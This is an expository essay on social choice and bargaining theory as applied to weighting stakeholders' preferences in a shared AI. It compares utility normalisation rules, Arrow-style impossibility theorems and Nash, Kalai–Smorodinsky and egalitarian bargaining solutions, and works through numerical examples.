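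But the gain from a reversal is also larger when the gap is wide. The expected gain is the chance of a reversal, which is proportional to the gap, times the gap itself, so it grows with the square of the gap. The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance, so equalising expected gains gives variance normalisation. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer this version, and tentatively favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

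The voting argument needs several assumptions about ignorance. It assumes that each decision involves finitely many options, and that whether one option is available gives no information about which others are. Most importantly, it assumes that swapping the labels on the options doesn't change the probabilities, so before anyone's values are known, every option is equally likely to rank first.

This last assumption explains why variance normalisation does so badly with D. If D were as likely as any other option to win, stakeholder 1 would have enormous power whenever a little influence could stop D from winning. Variance normalisation reduces stakeholder 1's weight to offset that power. But once we know that stakeholder 2 doesn't want D either, stakeholder 1 never gets to use that power. A designer who already knows the stakeholders' values has less reason to equalise influence over all the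 disputes that might have happened, as variance normalisation is meant to do.

Normalising by variance has some practical advantages. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that an AI usually can't search through all its policies for the best and worst, but it can estimate a variance from a sample. Armstrong also reports that Cotton-Barratt showed that the rule resists lying in some circumstances, when people don't know one another's utilities. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord intend the variance to cover all the options an agent might ever face, not only those currently available, so adding one option has less effect.

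### Using only the Pareto frontier

Whether an option is dominated depends on everyone's utilities, so a rule that uses one person's utilities at a time can't exclude the dominated options. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, the economists Yannai Gonczarowski and Ella Segev instead compute each person's range over the Pareto frontier. Every option on the frontier would have the highest weighted total for some choice of positive weights, and no dominated option could win under any such choice, so only options that could win affect the scale.

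Arrow reportedly considered range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options influence it, but later economists found axioms that support it. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They first argue that evidence about how strongly a person prefers one option to another has to come from comparing both with further options, so any meaningful comparison between people must depend on more than the two options under discussion. Karni and Weymark (2024) list several other derivations and obtain the rule themselves by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's, which requires impartiality when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

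Gonczarowski and Segev set out to measure how far an option falls short of the best available one. They define its inefficiency as the highest average normalised utility on the menu minus the option's own. In the example with A, B and C, B has an inefficiency of 0 and A and C have 0.05 each. Adding D, whose own inefficiency is 4.8, leaves those three numbers as they were. Their main theorem shows that this is the only measure, apart from the choice of an overall unit, that satisfies six axioms:

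1. If everyone likes one option at least as much as another, it is no more inefficient. If someone also strictly prefers it, it is less inefficient.
2. Swapping the names of the people changes nothing.
3. The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its outcomes.
4. Removing options does not change the differences in inefficiency between those that remain, provided that everyone's best option and worst undominated option stay equally good for them.
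5. If several copies of the same society exist side by side without affecting one another, the differences in inefficiency are the same as for a single copy.
6. Some option on every menu has an inefficiency of 0.

The first and third axioms make the measure a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the sixth fixes its zero. The weights could still differ between menus. The fourth axiom links menus that share the same two reference points for each person, and Gonczarowski and Segev construct a menu that they can link to any other in this way. Each person's weight must then be a constant divided by their frontier range. The second axiom makes the constants equal for everyone, and the fifth makes them the same for societies of any size.

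The fourth axiom is also the source of the rule's main advantage, because it already uses each person's worst undominated option as a reference point. Gonczarowski and Segev note that a similar proof leads to range normalisation if this is replaced with the person's worst option overall. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether Arrow was right about dominated options. It shows that someone who accepts the other five axioms, and wants the scale to depend on two reference points per person, has to choose between these two rules by choosing the reference points. Gonczarowski and Segev don't claim that their axioms are the only reasonable ones.

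Finding the frontier may also take a lot of computation. For example, when n objects are given to n people, one each, nobody expects a fast general method even for deciding whether a particular person could receive a particular object in some undominated allocation. But the rule uses only the worst object that each person could receive in an undominated allocation, and there is a fast algorithm for finding that.

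### What still moves the last two rules

The random dictator and frontier range rules ignore D because it is nobody's favourite and is not on the Pareto frontier. Suppose D is replaced with an option F that is worth −9 to stakeholder 1 and 1.01 to stakeholder 2. F is stakeholder 2's favourite, just ahead of C, and is on the Pareto frontier. Under both rules, stakeholder 1's relative weight falls to 0.10 and the AI chooses C. The problem returns because stakeholder 2 gains just 0.51 more from F than from D.

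Stakeholder 2 could achieve this even with the original D, if people could name their own favourites. A commenter on Armstrong's post about the random dictator suggested that stakeholders might name a policy they like less to worsen other people's position. If stakeholder 2 names D, stakeholder 1's possible gain over the random dictator rises from 0.5 to 5, while stakeholder 2's rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. Stakeholder 1's relative weight drops to 0.15, and stakeholder 2 gets C.

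With two equally weighted stakeholders, the random dictator and frontier range rules always agree. Each person's worst result on the frontier is the other person's favourite, and a random dictator picks that favourite half the time, so the random dictator normaliser is exactly half the frontier range. The two rules give different results when the assigned weights differ. If stakeholder 1 has an assigned weight of 0.9, the random dictator usually does what stakeholder 1 wants, which leaves stakeholder 1 little to gain. Dividing by this small gain raises stakeholder 1's weight further, so the 9 to 1 ratio between the assigned weights becomes 81 to 1 in the sum.

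Armstrong identified this double counting himself, and noted that it also happens when many people have similar views. Suppose six people share stakeholder 1's values and five share stakeholder 2's. Under range and frontier range, the two groups are weighted 6 to 5, and the AI chooses B. Under the random dictator, they are weighted 36 to 25, and it chooses A. Armstrong considered some obvious corrections, but they all made the weights jump in certain cases, and he wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

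Both rules also have a problem when people's interests nearly coincide. If everyone's favourite policy is ideal for a particular person, that person's random-dictator normaliser is zero. Armstrong handles this by considering only policies that are ideal for that person, which include everyone's favourites, and letting the others choose among them. This works because the person loses nothing under any of the favourites. The rules' results are harder to defend when the favourites would cost that person a very small amount of value.

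Suppose the AI gains an option E in addition to A, B and C, worth 0.95 to stakeholder 1 and 1 to stakeholder 2. E wins under range normalisation, with a total of 1.95 against 1.1 for B. But E dominates B and C, which leaves only A and E on the frontier. Stakeholder 1's frontier range shrinks from 1 to 0.05, so under frontier range stakeholder 1's weight rises 20-fold, and A and E tie even though A gives stakeholder 2 nothing. Frontier range always produces a tie when two people have equal weights and only two options are on the frontier, because each option is one person's best and the other's worst. For the same reason, the hospital on the vacant lot ties with the park under frontier range, whereas the hospital won by 1.2 to 1 under range normalisation.

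The dominated options B and C were useful here because they showed that a loss of 0.05 is small compared with what could have happened to stakeholder 1. This is the kind of evidence that Dhillon and Mertens have in mind. Without it, both frontier range and the random dictator would choose A if stakeholder 1's assigned weight were 1% larger than stakeholder 2's. Stakeholder 2 would then lose everything to spare stakeholder 1 a loss of 0.05.

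## Can any fair rule ignore the menu?

With range, variance and the other normalisers, adding an option can change the order of the existing ones. A rule that treats everyone alike and uses nothing except people's preferences can avoid this only by taking account of options that nobody can choose.

### Two kinds of independence

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow discusses a voting method that clubs often used. With four candidates, a voter's first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z comes second with 8. But if y withdraws and the club recounts using 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7 each, even though all three voters prefer x to y.

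Arrow thought a good method would not behave like this. If a candidate dies, he argued, the club should cross the name off every list and look only at how the voters rank the remaining candidates. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after the vote.

The club's recount does what Arrow recommends, since it uses only the voters' rankings of x, z and w, and removing y eliminated x's lead over z. The club could have preserved the lead by keeping the original points, but then the result would depend on opinions about y, who is no longer running. If the first two voters had ranked y below z, for example, x and z would have tied at 10.

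*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that preferences over unavailable options do not matter. *Menu independence* is a separate condition, which means that removing options does not alter the ranking of the rest. The recount satisfies only independence of irrelevant alternatives, while keeping the original points satisfies only menu independence. Arrow listed only independence of irrelevant alternatives among his conditions, but he built in menu independence by assuming that society ranks all conceivable options before it learns which ones are available.

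Peitler and Schlag state both conditions, along with three others. Here M is the menu, R is everyone's preferences over lotteries, and ≽(M,R) is the resulting collective ranking. Two rankings "agree on M" if they order all lotteries over M the same way.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | The collective ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility. | ≽(M,R) has an expected-utility representation. |
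| Strong Pareto | The collective ranking respects unanimity. | If x ≽ᵢ y for every person i, then x ≽(M,R) y. If also x ≻ᵢ y for someone, then x ≻(M,R) y. |
| Anonymity | Swapping preferences between people changes nothing. | If R′ is a permutation of R, then ≽(M,R′) = ≽(M,R). |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Preferences over unavailable options do not matter. | If R and R′ agree on M, then ≽(M,R) = ≽(M,R′). |
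| Menu independence | Removing options does not alter the ranking of the rest. | If M′ ⊆ M, then ≽(M,R) and ≽(M′,R) agree on M′. |

Their Proposition 1 is that no rule satisfies all five.

### Why the five axioms conflict

Two people and three options are enough for a short argument in the style of Arrow's proof. Suppose the menu contains only x and y, and the two people disagree about them. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the collective ranking of x and y can depend only on which of the two each person prefers. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who prefers which, and by menu independence, the ranking carries over to every larger menu. So the collective ranking of x and y must be the same whenever the two people disagree about them. The same goes for any other pair.

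Suppose that x then ranks at least as high as y. (If it doesn't, swap their names.) Now consider three sets of preferences:

| One person | The other person | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | y, z, x | x ranks at least as high as y by assumption, and both people prefer y to z, so x ranks above z. |
| y, x, z | z, y, x | Both people prefer y to x, and x ranks above z by the row above, so y ranks above z. |
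| y, z, x | z, x, y | y ranks above z by the row above, and both people prefer z to x, so y ranks above x. |

In the last row the two people disagree about x and y, so x should have ranked at least as high as y, which means the axioms contradict each other.

Arrow's voters only put options in order. Choices among gambles reveal more, but Amartya Sen in 1970, and Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler in 1977, proved impossibility results for preferences that contain this extra information, as *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) notes. The extra information doesn't help because gambles only show how large one gap is compared with another, so they reveal nothing about strength of preference unless there are at least three options. If only two options count, one is at the top of a person's scale and the other is at the bottom, however much or little the person cares.

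An example in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows what Arrow's conditions exclude. Two people have utilities of 1 and 0 for one option, 0 and 1 for another, and both have utility α for a third, the compromise. It seems reasonable to rank the compromise last if α is close to 0 and first if α is close to 1, but the conditions require its rank to be the same for every α between 0 and 1.

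### What unavailable options can reveal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* describes two reactions to such results. Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others think it unreasonable to require all of Arrow's conditions at once.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames Arrow's impossibility result on independence of irrelevant alternatives. He imagines a sympathetic observer who must rank options for a group without knowing what each option would be like for each person, so she uses people's rankings as evidence. She has consistent beliefs and preferences, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike. By Arrow's theorem, her rankings must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pearce therefore takes the theorem to show that the condition throws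 away useful information. For example, if a candidate dies, how voters ranked that candidate against the living ones is still evidence about how much they care.

If one of the two conditions must be dropped, this is a good reason to drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. However, Pearce's observer forms a single ranking of all the options from what people report, without considering which options are available. The argument therefore assumes menu independence, so it can't show that menu independence is the better condition to keep.

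Pearce also gives an example with five kindergarten children. Four prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, so x looks better. Then a messenger explains that each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has an illness that is fatal under x and cured under y. Nobody's ranking has changed, but y is now obviously better. Pearce points out that independence of irrelevant alternatives plays no role here, because there are only two options. He objects that rankings alone contain too little information.

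Peitler and Schlag adapt the example to unavailable options by adding, for each of the first four children, an imaginary outcome in which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. These outcomes show that one toy is a tiny part of what each child could lose.

One argument against menu independence uses an example from Sen. A guest may prefer to take nothing when one apple is left in a bowl, but prefer to take an apple when there are two. A group's fair share might likewise depend on what is available.

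This example is weaker than the kindergarten one, because taking the last apple and leaving one for somebody else are different outcomes. Anyone who describes outcomes in that much detail can explain the guest's behaviour without giving up menu independence.

### Two rules that escape the impossibility

Peitler and Schlag weaken each condition just enough to make a rule possible. They call an option *comparable* relative to a set of other options if, for every person, some lottery over that set, possibly a different one for each person, is exactly as good as the option. This means each person finds the option no better than their best option in the set and no worse than their worst. On the vacant lot, the library is comparable relative to the park and the clinic, because Ana finds it as good as a 60% chance of the park and Ben finds it as good as a 50% chance. The hospital isn't, because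 Ben prefers it to both the park and the clinic.

Each of their two theorems keeps rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity:

- Theorem 1 keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives, but requires menu independence only when the removed options are comparable relative to those that remain. The only rule that satisfies these axioms adds up utilities normalised from 0 to 1 over the menu.
- Theorem 2 keeps menu independence, but lets preferences over unavailable options matter unless those options are comparable relative to the others. The only rule that satisfies these axioms adds up utilities normalised from 0 to 1 over all possible options, available or not.

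Call these the *menu rule* and the *setting rule*. Both are forms of relative utilitarianism, and they differ only in the reference set.

The kindergarten example shows how much this matters. Suppose every child rates y at 0.99 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is survival with 1,001 toys.

| Option | Menu rule, with only x and y available | Setting rule |
|---|---|---|
| x: the fifth child dies, the others get 1,001 toys | **4** | 4 |
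| y: everyone lives, with 1,000 toys | 1 | **4.95** |

The menu rule lets the fifth child die. With two options on the menu, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the menu rule is a majority vote. If the menu also included letting any one of the other four children die instead, the menu rule would switch to y.

The menu rule also satisfies only a weak version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many economists use a stricter version, in which the ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences between those two, even when others are on the menu. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example with three options in which the menu rule fails the stricter version. One person's normalised utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first option beats the second by a total of 4/3 to 1. If the first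 person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank the two as before. Sen showed in 1993 that under the stricter version, dropping menu independence does not remove the impossibility.

### How the proof fixes the weights

The proof of Theorem 1 is easiest to follow in the vacant lot example with the hospital available. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the collective ranking maximises a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, so only the ratio of their weights remains to be found. If an arena worth 0 to Ana and 40 to Ben is also an option, then the park and the arena are *polar* options, meaning each is best for one person and worst for everyone else.

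1. Adding the arena doesn't change the ranking of the other buildings, because it is comparable relative to them. Ana likes it as much as the clinic, and Ben likes it as much as the hospital.
2. Removing everything except the park and the arena doesn't change how those two rank, because for both people the other buildings lie between them.
3. When only the park and the arena remain, they must tie, because Ana and Ben are in mirror-image positions.
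4. A tie means that Ana's 10 units count for as much as Ben's 40, so each of Ana's units has four times the weight of one of Ben's.

Anonymity alone doesn't establish the tie, because a rule that always favours parks would satisfy it. Suppose the park ranks at least as high as the arena. By anonymity, it still does after Ana and Ben swap preferences and the park becomes Ben's favourite. Peitler and Schlag then add an exact copy of each building and remove the originals. Preferences over the originals no longer affect the ranking, so Peitler and Schlag can exchange those preferences. When they restore the originals, the park is Ana's favourite again and the arena is Ben's, but now the arena ranks at least as high as the park. Both results can hold only if the two buildings tie.

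The proof of Theorem 2 applies the same steps to the set of all possible options. Menu independence then implies that the same weights apply to every menu.

Both proofs use these imaginary options, so they require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or eight for Ana and Ben. The theorems fail with 2n or fewer, because every option might then be somebody's sole best or sole worst. In that case, no option would be comparable relative to the rest, and the weakened axioms would put no limit on the weights. Peitler and Schlag don't settle the cases from 2n + 1 to 2n + 3.

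### Why the range wins

These theorems don't show that the range is a better normaliser than its rivals, because comparability already singles out each person's best and worst options. Variance normalisation fails the weakened form of menu independence because adding a copy of an existing option can change the weights, and frontier range fails it because adding a comparable option can push others off the frontier.

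A weaker axiom would only require rules to ignore *redundant* options. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the other options is equally good for everyone. The library is comparable but not redundant, since Ana and Ben need different lotteries to match it. Peitler and Schlag show that other rules then become possible. One of them adds 1 to each person's normalised utility, finds the lottery that maximises the product of these sums, and uses each person's sum under that lottery as their weight. For the original vacant lot, this lottery picks the library with certainty, so Ana's weight is 1.6 and Ben's is 1.5.

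Dhillon and Mertens did use the axiom about redundant options in 1999, so they needed further axioms, including a technical one about continuity, to derive relative utilitarianism. Their main change to Arrow's conditions was to let the collective ranking depend on the intensity of people's preferences. They took menu independence for granted, so their result corresponds to the setting rule.

Dhillon had earlier replaced continuity with a condition on groups. If society is split into two groups and each group's collective ranking favours an option, society must favour it too. Dhillon also asked how a theory that starts with no comparisons between people ends up with a full set of them. All the axioms contribute, but anonymity is the best single explanation because it rules out using different scales for different people.

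### What the theorems imply for growing capability

Peitler and Schlag do not discuss AI, but their theorems suggest how the weights would change as a system gains options. Under the menu rule, a new option changes the weights if it is better than someone's previous best or worse than someone's previous worst, unless it stretches everyone's range by the same factor. Under the setting rule, the weights change only when the view of what is possible is revised, never because the system gains new abilities.

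The drawback of this stability is that an option can lower someone's weight even when it isn't available. Suppose the designers always counted the hospital as possible, although the AI could not yet build it. Ben's range is then 40 from the beginning, so he has less weight and the park beats the library. Ben gets nothing from the park, whereas the menu rule would have given him the library.

The setting rule also doesn't help if nobody had thought of a hospital. When an architect, or the AI itself, first proposes one, the set of possible options grows, and the weights shift just as they would under the menu rule. The setting rule therefore keeps the weights fixed when an AI becomes able to do something people had already imagined, but not when it discovers something nobody had considered. The rule also requires everyone to have a best and a worst possible option. A total utilitarian who always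 wants more happy lives has no best option unless something, such as the laws of physics, limits how many there can be.

The menu rule has a different problem when an AI makes many small decisions. With only two options, it amounts to majority voting, so it is subject to the paradox Arrow began with. Suppose one person ranks disarmament first, cold war second and hot war third. Another ranks cold war first, hot war second and disarmament third, and the last ranks hot war first, disarmament second and cold war third. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. An AI that normalised afresh for each pair could switch from hot war to cold war, then to disarmament, then back to hot war.

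Partly for this reason, Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting rule for policymakers, who often decide one proposal at a time, and the menu rule for bargaining. They advise against inventing a reference set for each occasion, because a planner could then justify almost any choice.

### Comparisons from outside the preferences

The remaining way out is to use information about how much people gain that does not come from their preferences. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, ask which changes to people's utility numbers should leave the collective ranking unchanged. If rescaling each person's numbers separately should not affect the ranking, independence and strong Pareto lead to dictatorship. If a planner can compare gains between people, everyone's numbers can only be rescaled by the same factor, although each person's zero can still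 move separately. In that case, the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity is the sum of utilities.

No normaliser is then needed. If one of Ana's original units is worth one of Ben's, the library beats the park whether or not anyone can build a hospital. When the hospital becomes available, it wins with 42, and the older options keep their order.

Any rule without a dictator compares people in some way, because it decides whose preference prevails when they conflict. Clifford Hildreth pointed this out in 1953, as Pearce recounts, though some economists have rejected such comparisons as meaningless. Normalising is one way to make the comparison. The case for using a comparison from outside the menu depends on whether one exists that is better than normalising.

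A comparison of people's welfare would have to cover gains, not just how well off people are. If a planner can compare only levels of welfare, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that similar axioms lead to a rule that gives priority to the worst off. They consider it most natural to allow both kinds of comparison, but then their axioms no longer single out the sum. The comparison would also have to cover options that nobody has experienced, since a more capable AI adds those. Even with a correct exchange rate, Carla would still receive almost everything as resources grew, just as she would with frozen weights.

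Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit. Peitler and Schlag compare money with the setting rule in an example where a firm sells to students and adults. With separate prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. If the law requires a single price, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus is how much more than the price buyers would have been willing to pay. The totals below show the results under the two rules for one student and one adult, assuming the two groups are the same size.

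| Measure | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumer surplus | $71,250 | **$82,500** |
| Setting rule | **0.50** | 0.39 |
| Menu rule | 1 | 1 |

A single price gives the adults $18,750 more surplus than separate prices do and the students $7,500 less, so total surplus is higher with a single price. The setting rule instead measures each group's surplus as a share of what it would get if the product were free. On that scale, a single price lowers the students' surplus by about 19% and raises the adults' by about 8%, so the rule favours separate prices. The menu rule gives a tie, because there are only two options and each group prefers a different one.

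Another problem with using money as a common unit is that the answer can depend on which good serves as money. Suppose one person values a loaf of bread at three coins, another values a coin at two loaves, and an AI can give either a loaf to the first person or two coins to the second. The loaf is worth more if the AI measures value in coins (3 to 2), but the two coins are worth more if it measures in loaves (4 to 1).

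## Do bargaining solutions handle a larger menu better?

Normalisation puts people's utilities in units meant to be fair, then adds them. In a survey of ways to combine utilities, Abram Demski describes the alternative of choosing fairly among the Pareto-optimal outcomes themselves. Bargaining theory does this by starting from what each person would get without an agreement and looking for a fair improvement on that.

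The *disagreement point*, d, lists everyone's utility if no agreement is reached. For a shared AI, it could be the utility people get from the system's default behavior, or what they would have if nobody ran it. The menu includes lotteries over the available options. The symbol bᵢ stands for the highest utility person i can get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best-known solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived the main alternative from a different set of axioms. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules that divide the gains in a fixed ratio. Peitler and Schlag recommend a form of relative utilitarianism.

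| Solution | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Nash | the highest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the highest point at which (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(bᵢ − dᵢ) is equal for everyone |
| Relative utilitarian | the highest sum of (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(bᵢ − dᵢ) |
| Proportional | the highest point at which (uᵢ − dᵢ)/pᵢ is equal for everyone, with each pᵢ fixed in advance |

A proportional solution with equal pᵢ is called *egalitarian*. Proportional solutions need everyone's numbers to be in a common unit, because doubling all of Ben's numbers changes the outcome, which it doesn't do under the other three solutions.

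Suppose the vacant lot stays empty if Ana and Ben can't agree, and an empty lot is worth 0 to each of them. For the egalitarian solution, let one of Ana's original units equal one of Ben's.

| Solution | Ana and Ben, without the hospital | Ana and Ben, with the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 and 5 | 5 and 25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.45 and 5.45 | 5.56 and 22.2 |
| Relative utilitarian | 6 and 5 | 2 and 40 |
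| Egalitarian | 5.45 and 5.45 | 8.33 and 8.33 |

Under relative utilitarianism, the hospital is built for certain. The other methods use a lottery between the hospital and the park, and Nash's solution gives the hospital a 5/8 chance. Ana still loses under Nash's solution, but much less than under relative utilitarianism.

Bargaining solutions also deal well with options that would ruin somebody. Option D, which nobody wanted, and option F, which troubled even the random dictator and frontier range rules, were both worth −9 to stakeholder 1. If both stakeholders have a disagreement utility of 0, neither option affects any of the four solutions. (An option like F can still matter if it is so valuable to stakeholder 2 that a small chance of it, mixed with something stakeholder 1 likes, leaves both above 0.)

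This protection depends on how one defines bᵢ. Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes the mutual worth bargaining solution, a close relative of the relative utilitarian solution. It divides each person's utility by what that person would pay to move from the default to controlling every decision. Someone with that much control could push others below the default, so an option that enriches one person by ruining another would still change the weights.

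### The weights inside Nash's solution

Nash's solution multiplies gains instead of adding them, but it has weights too. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, and a small change in uᵢ changes the logarithm of uᵢ − dᵢ by that change divided by uᵢ − dᵢ. At the solution, no feasible move can raise the total. The solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which person i's weight is

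1/(uᵢ* − dᵢ),

where uᵢ* is person i's utility at the solution. On a smooth frontier, these are the only weights that would select that point, apart from multiplying them all by the same number.

Nash's proof relies on this. It rescales both people's utilities so that each gains exactly 1 at the solution. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that pair and the solution would give gains whose product is above 1.

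In an example from the same paper, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5, and one of Jack's units counts as much as 2.4 of Bill's. When values are compared at this rate, every object ends up with the person who values it more. The knife, for instance, is worth 6 units to Bill and 2 to Jack, which count as 4.8 of Bill's.

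If Jack also has a camera in Nash's example, worth 14 to Bill and 1 to Jack, then Bill gets the camera but Jack now keeps the knife. Bill gains 20 and Jack gains 6, so one of Jack's units counts as much as 3.33 of Bill's, which makes the knife count for more if Jack has it. The weights changed because the menu grew, as they do under range normalisation.

Adding an option that the Nash solution doesn't choose never changes its weights. Suppose that instead of the camera, Jack owns an umbrella worth 3 to Bill and 2 to Jack. Under the Nash solution, Jack keeps the umbrella and the rest of the bargain stays the same. But the umbrella raises the most that Bill could gain without making Jack worse off from 18 to 19, which changes Bill's normaliser under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions.

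The umbrella has no effect under Nash's solution because Nash took it as an axiom that the solution to a large menu is also the solution to any smaller menu inside it that still contains that solution. Economists call this axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same name they give Arrow's condition, but unlike Arrow's condition it concerns the chosen option. Nash reasoned that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other bargains, and that such a promise shouldn't change what is fair.

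Critics reply that the bargains not chosen still affect how much each side can reasonably demand. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that the axiom requires the same choice even when removing options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power. Bill could point out that the umbrella gives him more to hope for, but Nash's solution gives him nothing extra for it. Ignoring unchosen options is also the solution's main attraction for an AI that keeps learning new plans, since it never chooses most of them.

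### Losing from a larger menu

The standard objection to Nash's solution is an example from Kalai and Smorodinsky. Two people each get 0 if they disagree. The smaller menu contains the utility pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), and all lotteries over them. The larger menu replaces (0.75, 0.75) with (1, 0.7). It still contains everything on the smaller menu, because a lottery with a 75% chance of (1, 0.7) and a 25% chance of (0, 1) yields (0.75, 0.775).

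| Solution | Smaller menu | Larger menu |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |
| Relative utilitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |
| Egalitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |

Whatever the first person gets, the larger menu lets the second person have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's solution and relative utilitarianism both reduce the second person's utility from 0.75 to 0.7, which is hard to explain to that person.

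Each person's utility runs from 0 to 1 on both menus, so the normalisers and the relative utilitarian weights stay the same, yet the second person still loses. Under Nash's solution, the second person loses even though their relative weight rises from 1 to 1.43. The loss comes from the new option (1, 0.7), which gives the first person so much that it is chosen at either weight. Keeping everyone's weight constant would therefore not protect people from losing when the AI improves.

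The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids the loss by giving both people the same fraction of their best result. In this example, those best results stay at 1, so the common fraction can only rise when the frontier moves outwards. More generally, with two people, neither loses when the menu grows without changing either person's best result.

However, new abilities often change somebody's best result. Suppose the AI can build the arena, worth 0 to Ana and 40 to Ben, instead of the hospital. Ben's best result rises from 10 to 40, and Ana's stays at 10. For both to get the same fraction of their best result, Ben must now gain four units for every one Ana gains. The solution gives Ben 20 and Ana 5, which is less than the 5.45 Ana had before the arena became possible.

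### What it costs to guarantee that nobody loses

*Strong monotonicity* requires that nobody ever loses when the menu grows. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* notes that this requirement is known to conflict with *scale invariance*, which requires that rescaling one person's numbers does not affect the outcome.

A third menu shows the conflict. It contains (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1.2) and all lotteries over them. If scale invariance holds, we can divide the first person's numbers by 2 and the second person's by 1.2, which makes their positions identical. An efficient rule that treats them alike then gives each person half of their best result, or (1, 0.6). But this menu contains everything on the smaller menu in the previous example, where the same rule must choose (0.75, 0.75), so the second person loses 0.15 when the menu grows. Every efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule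 produces this loss, including Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore needs a common unit, and the proportional solutions use one. To see why equal gains follow from strong monotonicity, let x be the largest gain that everyone can have at once. On a smaller menu where each person can gain anything up to x, a rule that treats people alike and never passes up an improvement for everybody gives each person x. The full menu contains the smaller one, so by strong monotonicity nobody gets less than x on it. If nobody can gain more than x without leaving someone else with less than x, then nobody gets more than x either.

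*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the result to settings where subgroups can also cooperate on their own. Given some weaker axioms, the egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones, and they again require comparing gains between people.

The guarantee also requires leaving some gains unused. If the AI could build only the hospital, Ana could gain 2 and Ben 40. An egalitarian solution would hold Ben to 2, even though Ana would lose nothing if he got the other 38. Giving him the other 38 would break the guarantee, because he would lose some of it if new options later allowed more equal gains.

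In the resource example, an AI divides R units between Carla, who values every unit equally, and Dan, whose utility is logarithmic. If the two disagree, both get nothing. The example shows how differently the bargaining solutions respond as R grows.

| Units to divide | Dan's share: relative utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 34% | 36% | 78% |
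| 1,000 | 14% | 16% | 22% | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 14% | 99.999% |

Under every solution, both people receive more of the resource in each row than in the row above. But Dan's share of the total shrinks under the three solutions that don't depend on the units used to measure utility. The egalitarian solution leaves Carla with 6.9 units of the resource out of 1,000, because Dan needs an enormous amount to gain as much utility as she gets from a few units.

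A different exchange rate helps Carla, but her share still shrinks as the number of units grows. If the designers choose a rate that gives Dan 32% of the first 10 units, as under relative utilitarianism, the same rate gives him 97% of 1,000 units. A constant exchange rate therefore favours Dan when the AI equalises gains, although it favoured Carla when the AI added utilities with frozen weights.

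If Eva, who has square-root utility, takes Dan's place, her share stays constant under all three rules. She gets 25% under relative utilitarianism, 33% under Nash's solution and 38% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

### Three or more people

Nash's solution works the same way for any number of people, but Roth used two menus in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* to show that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not.

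On the smaller menu, three people can have utilities of (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), the disagreement point (0, 0, 0), or any lottery over these. An efficient rule must choose a lottery between the first two, so the third person gets 1. The larger menu contains every combination in which nobody gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2. Everyone is in the same position on this menu, so a symmetric and efficient rule gives each person 2/3. The larger menu contains the smaller one, and each person's best result is 1 on both, but the third person's utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

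So no rule for three or more people can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic, even if it only has to be monotonic when everyone's best result stays the same. The theorem doesn't assume scale invariance, so a common unit would not help.

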